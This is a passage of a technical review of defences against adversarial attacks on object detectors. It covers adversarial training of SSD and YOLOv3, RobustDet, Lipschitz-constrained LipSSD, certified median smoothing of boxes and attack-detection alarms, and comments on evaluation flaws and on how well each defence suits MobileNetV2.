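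Averages also hide large differences between classes. Under the class-balanced attack, the class-balanced VOC detector kept an average precision of 43.5 for cars but only 9.3 for dogs, 8.7 for cats and 3.3 for cows. Bottles and potted plants also scored 10 or less. mAP doesn't show what went wrong for any of these low-scoring classes, though the four-legged animals may be easy to relabel as one another.

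Attacking every training image with ten gradient steps would make training roughly ten times slower. Chen and colleagues therefore adopt a shortcut from classifier training. They use each batch four times in a row, updating both the weights and the perturbation on each pass. The perturbation becomes stronger over the four passes without a separate attack.

Scores from different papers aren't always comparable, even when the attack has the same name. DAG reduced mAP to 0.3 on Zhang and Wang's undefended SSD, but only to 29.1 on Chen and colleagues'. Success against a weak implementation of DAG is therefore little evidence that a defence works.

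### Why robust detectors get worse at clean images

Dong and colleagues report that classifiers usually lose only a little accuracy on clean images through adversarial training, while detectors lose almost 30 points. They trained an adversarially trained detector for a few more steps on one batch of images, then measured its loss on another. Training on clean images helped with other clean images but raised the loss on most attacked ones. Training on attacked images raised the loss on most clean ones by a larger amount.

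They also compared the gradients of the weights for the two kinds of image, with

$$R = \frac{g_{clean}^{\top}\, g_{adv}}{\|g_{adv}\|^2}.$$

A small training step on attacked images lowers their loss by an amount proportional to $\|g_{adv}\|^2$ and lowers the loss on clean images by $R$ times that amount. If $R$ is 0.3, the clean loss falls by 30% of that amount, and if $R$ is −0.2, it rises by 20% of it. Dong and colleagues interpret any large value as harmful interference, which seems too strong, because a large positive value means that the same step lowers both losses. The negative values they found in the first few layers are better evidence of a conflict.

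Dong and colleagues' detector, RobustDet, is an SSD that can use different filters for clean and attacked images. An extra network, the adversarial image discriminator, takes the image and outputs weights $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$ that sum to 1. Each modified layer then applies the mixture $\sum_i \pi_i K_i$ of its $M$ sets of filters. Another component is trained to reconstruct the clean image from the backbone's features, which encourages the features to stay the same when the image is perturbed. Dong and colleagues report about the same accuracy on clean images as ordinary SSD.

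An attacker who knows about the discriminator would look for a perturbation that spoils the detections while the discriminator still classifies the image as clean. Very faint perturbations may have this effect without being designed to. Winter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, Chen and Hu which suggests that the discriminator works mainly against strong perturbations and less well against weak ones.

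Dong and colleagues also examined labels and boxes separately, and found that attacks on an adversarially trained SSD degraded its box locations less than its class labels. This agrees with the gap between label and box attacks in the scores above.

### A backbone that has already seen attacks

Li, Chen and Hu also propose a defence that does not change the detector's design. It starts from a backbone pretrained on attacked images instead of clean ones, and Winter and colleagues describe the gain in robustness as significant.

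This would suit MobileNetV2, since anyone who trains a detector needs a pretrained backbone anyway. But a classifier's training images have no box annotations, so any protection for the offsets has to come from the shared features. The detection head starts from random weights and could still turn a small change in those features into a large shift in the box. Counting displaced boxes separately would show whether that happens.

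### Training YOLOv3 on the 2026 attacks

Winter and colleagues fine-tuned their COCO-trained YOLOv3 for 50 epochs on attacked versions of the VOC 2007 training images. They almost certainly attacked each image only once. OSFD takes 44 seconds per image, so repeating it for all 5,011 images in every epoch would have taken about four months on one graphics card. The SSD methods recompute the attack as the weights change, so the detector trains against its current weaknesses, whereas a fixed set of attacked images exploits only the weaknesses the detector had at the start.

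The table gives mAP. The OSFD and PhantomSponges perturbations come from YOLOv3.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | EBAD, ε = 50 | CAA, ε = 30 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 60.6 | 66.3 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 65.1 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
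| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Clean fine-tuning alone accounts for only a small part of the gains under OSFD and the strong EBAD attack.

The separate measures show which output each kind of training protects. Each cell gives APloc, then CSR.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.6 / 85.8 | 64.0 / 41.7 | 5.2 / 25.6 |
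| EBAD, ε = 50 | 74.5 / 79.9 | 72.8 / 73.9 | 57.5 / 66.4 |
| OSFD | 77.7 / 82.2 | 66.6 / 62.7 | 73.8 / 78.1 |

Under EBAD, which changes labels, the detector trained on OSFD still loses almost 20 points of CSR, while the one trained on EBAD loses only 6. Under OSFD, which causes many false detections, the detector trained on EBAD loses 17 points of APloc, while the one trained on OSFD loses 4.

Faster R-CNN shows the same pattern more strongly. After training on EBAD, it has a CSR of 64.8 but an APloc of only 41.0 under OSFD. It still finds and correctly labels nearly two thirds of the objects, so false or badly placed boxes must account for much of the drop in APloc. Training on EBAD evidently helped this detector keep its labels without teaching it to avoid bad boxes. After training on OSFD, its CSR is 82.0 and its APloc is 74.6.

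Mixing the attacks addresses both weaknesses. When EBAD images replace a quarter of the OSFD images, YOLOv3's mAP under strong EBAD rises from 53.5 to 64.8, and its mAP under OSFD hardly changes. The paper's APloc and CSR values for the two uneven mixes appear to be swapped, since the mix with the lower mAP scores higher on both measures on clean images. CSR under strong EBAD is above 72 in either row, compared with 62.7 for OSFD alone.

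Winter and colleagues conclude that a fully attacked training set is more efficient than one mixed with clean images. This is clearly true for CAA. When only a quarter of the training images carried CAA perturbations, mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0. The case is weaker for OSFD, since training with a quarter of the images attacked gave 64.1 under OSFD, compared with 69.1 for a full set. Scores on clean images were 74.1, 71.8, 72.8 and 73.5 with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% OSFD images. There is no obvious reason for the dip in the middle, so differences of a point or two in these tables may be variation between training runs.

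### Did the tests attack the trained detector?

A fair test recomputes the perturbations with the defended detector's weights. Winter and colleagues don't say whether they did this, and their scores suggest they didn't. The YOLOv3 trained on strong EBAD images has an mAP of 68.7 on clean images, 69.4 under CAA and 70.0 under EBAD, both with ε = 10. An attacker who has the weights can always leave the image unchanged, so a working attack shouldn't raise the score.

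Zhang and Wang found the same thing in a test where the perturbations definitely came from other detectors. Their defended SSD scored between 49.1 and 49.5 on those images, compared with 48.0 on clean ones. It may have scored higher on the perturbed images because it had trained only on attacked images. The same SSD scored about 30 when the attack used its own weights.

If Winter and colleagues reused the old perturbations, the 69.1 under OSFD doesn't show how YOLOv3 would perform against new ones. The score is still some evidence of robustness, because OSFD perturbations transfer well to detectors with quite different weights. But it isn't comparable with the 20 to 40 points that the defended SSDs kept on VOC under new white-box attacks, so the difference isn't evidence of seven years of progress. Recomputing OSFD for the whole VOC test set would take about 60 hours for each defended detector.

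### Limiting how far the class scores can move

LipSSD limits how strongly the network can react to any perturbation, so it doesn't need attacked images in training. Lébé and colleagues build it from layers with a bounded Lipschitz constant. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image and every perturbation. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a network made of layers with a constant of 1 has a constant of at most 1.

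Shrinking the weights until each layer meets the limit would be simple, but it would weaken the signal and the gradients from layer to layer. LipSSD instead makes the weight matrix of each convolution nearly orthogonal, so that it preserves lengths. It does this by repeating

$$M \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}M - \tfrac{1}{2}MM^{\top}M,$$

which pushes every singular value of the matrix towards 1. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one round and 0.995 after two. The usual ReLU activations give way to GroupSort, which sorts values in small groups and therefore also preserves their length.

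In LipSSD, the backbone and the classification head follow these rules, but the box head doesn't. Lébé and colleagues left it unconstrained because they consider it an open question how well Lipschitz networks can handle regression. The features that reach the box head still can't change much, so the boxes get some protection, but the head may multiply a small change by any factor it has learned.

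Labels come closer to having a guarantee than boxes do, but only against small perturbations. If the class logits have a Lipschitz constant of $L$, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change the gap between two of them by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon$. With $L = 1$, a "dog" logit that leads "cat" by 0.8 stays ahead for any perturbation smaller than 0.57. LipSSD keeps one pooling layer from the original SSD that triples the bound for all later layers, which lowers this limit to 0.19. Spread evenly over a 300×300 image, a perturbation of that size changes each colour value by less than a tenth of a level. Lébé and colleagues don't claim any guarantee for LipSSD, and their evidence for it is its scores under attack.

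A temperature $\tau$ in the classification loss sets the balance between accuracy and robustness:

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{CE}(\tau z, y).$$

In the earlier example, the logit for "dog" exceeds the logit for "cat" by 0.8, and there are no other classes. At $\tau = 10$, the predicted probability of "dog" is 0.9997, so training can barely reduce the loss further. At $\tau = 1$, the probability is 0.69, and training keeps pushing the logits apart. A low temperature therefore gives wider margins and a more robust detector, but it lowers accuracy. The temperature doesn't apply to the box loss.

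Lébé and colleagues attack the defended detector using its own gradients, with 40 steps for PGD, 50 for TOG and 100 for DAG. This tests the defence against an informed attacker, because the defence is in the weights and there is no separate module to get around. Layers that preserve gradients should also make the attack easier to optimise, so a high score is less likely to come from a broken attack. They report better robustness on the KITTI driving data and the LARD runway images, with little loss of clean accuracy. For VOC, which was harder, they made a second version that scales up the layers' outputs, which improves accuracy but loosens the bound.

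LipSSD can also be combined with adversarial training. On VOC, the combination beat an ordinary adversarially trained SSD by 15 points of mAP in the best case, on attacks that neither had seen in training. The L2 budgets in these tests are far smaller than a change of 8 levels to every colour value, so the scores provide little evidence about resistance to changes that large.

### A guarantee for box coordinates

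Winter and colleagues credit Chiang and colleagues (2020) with the first certified defence for object detectors. A certified defence has a mathematical guarantee that holds for every perturbation within a stated L2 budget. This one treats detection as regression and smooths the output with a median. It needs no training and works with any detector.

Take one coordinate, such as the left edge of the dog's box. The defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, runs the detector on every noisy copy and reports the median of the left edges. Let $q_p$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the left edges falls when the image is clean. For any perturbation with an L2 size of at most $\epsilon$, the standard result for Gaussian smoothing is

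$$q_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)} \;\le\; \text{median under attack} \;\le\; q_{\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that an attack only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy images. If the shift is small compared with the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds largely overlap, and the median can't move far.

For $\epsilon = \sigma$, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Suppose the dog's box is 100 pixels square and these percentiles lie 8 pixels either side of the median for all four edges. At worst, the attacker can pull every edge inwards by 8 pixels, which leaves an IoU of about 0.71 with the original smoothed box. No attack within that budget can therefore push the IoU below a threshold of 0.5, however much the attacker knows about the defence.

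Labels need separate treatment because a median requires ordered values, and class labels such as "cat" and "bus" have no order. A defence can group the boxes by class before taking medians. The detector may also produce different numbers of boxes for the noisy copies, so the defence has to decide which boxes belong to the same object. If the detector misses an object in most of the copies, the defence can't compute a useful median for it.

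The guarantee is weak against the perturbations that most attack papers use. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1 is equivalent to 64 colour levels and is clearly visible. At this noise level, an L2 budget of 1 gives $\epsilon/\sigma = 4$, so the limits become the 0.003rd and 99.997th percentiles, which barely constrain the box. Changing every value of a 300×300 image by 8 levels gives a ratio of about 65. More noise would lower the ratio, but the detector would soon stop finding objects.

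The computing cost is high too. With 1,000 noisy copies, a detector that needs 20 milliseconds per image takes 20 seconds.

### Raising an alarm

Some defences only try to recognise attacked images. They don't correct the label or the box, but their warnings allow a system to discard the detections or ask a person to check them.

Görnhardt and colleagues use Hadamard-coded outputs, which give each class a string of bits that differs from every other class's string in half of its positions. An output that fits none of the strings well is a reason to suspect an attack. The strings represent only classes, so this check might miss an attack that moves the box but leaves the class output clean. An attacker who knows about the defence would aim for an output that closely matches the wrong class's string, so a confident label flip is a more important test than a perturbation that only scrambles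 the output.

Attacks have also targeted defences that rely on context. Winter and colleagues describe SCEME, a 2020 method that learns which objects normally appear together and flags detections that don't fit. ADC, a 2022 attack, was designed to fool the detector and pass such context checks at the same time. CAA's relabelling of neighbouring objects to match the false label could also help an attack pass them. Context checks are even less useful against box displacement, since a "car" box that has moved 40 pixels along the road still fits the scene.

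### Defences on small networks

Zhang and Wang, Chen and colleagues, and Winter and colleagues tested defended detectors with VGG-16, ResNet-50 or Darknet-53 backbones, all much larger than MobileNetV2. Scores varied somewhat with the backbone: under DAG, SSD defended with Zhang and Wang's method had an mAP of 28.5 with VGG-16, 26.2 with Darknet-53 and 22.9 with ResNet-50. These results can't be used to predict a compact network's score. A network with few weights could lose more accuracy if clean and attacked images compete for the same weights, as Dong and colleagues argue.

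Adversarial training is still the easiest of these defences to try on an SSDLite detector, since it changes only the training images. Training can start from the pretrained weights.

LipSSD is a poor match because its constraints rule out starting from ordinary pretrained weights and would be hard to apply to MobileNetV2. Each of MobileNetV2's ten shortcuts adds a block's input to its output, which can double the Lipschitz bound. Together, they could increase the bound by a factor of 1,024 unless the designer averaged the two branches instead of adding them. A depthwise filter acts on a single channel, and if it must also preserve every length, it can only shift the map or flip its sign. A compact version would therefore need looser constraints in the depthwise layers.

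Whatever the defence, the test should recompute the label-only, box-only and joint attacks on the defended weights and count the outcome for each object.
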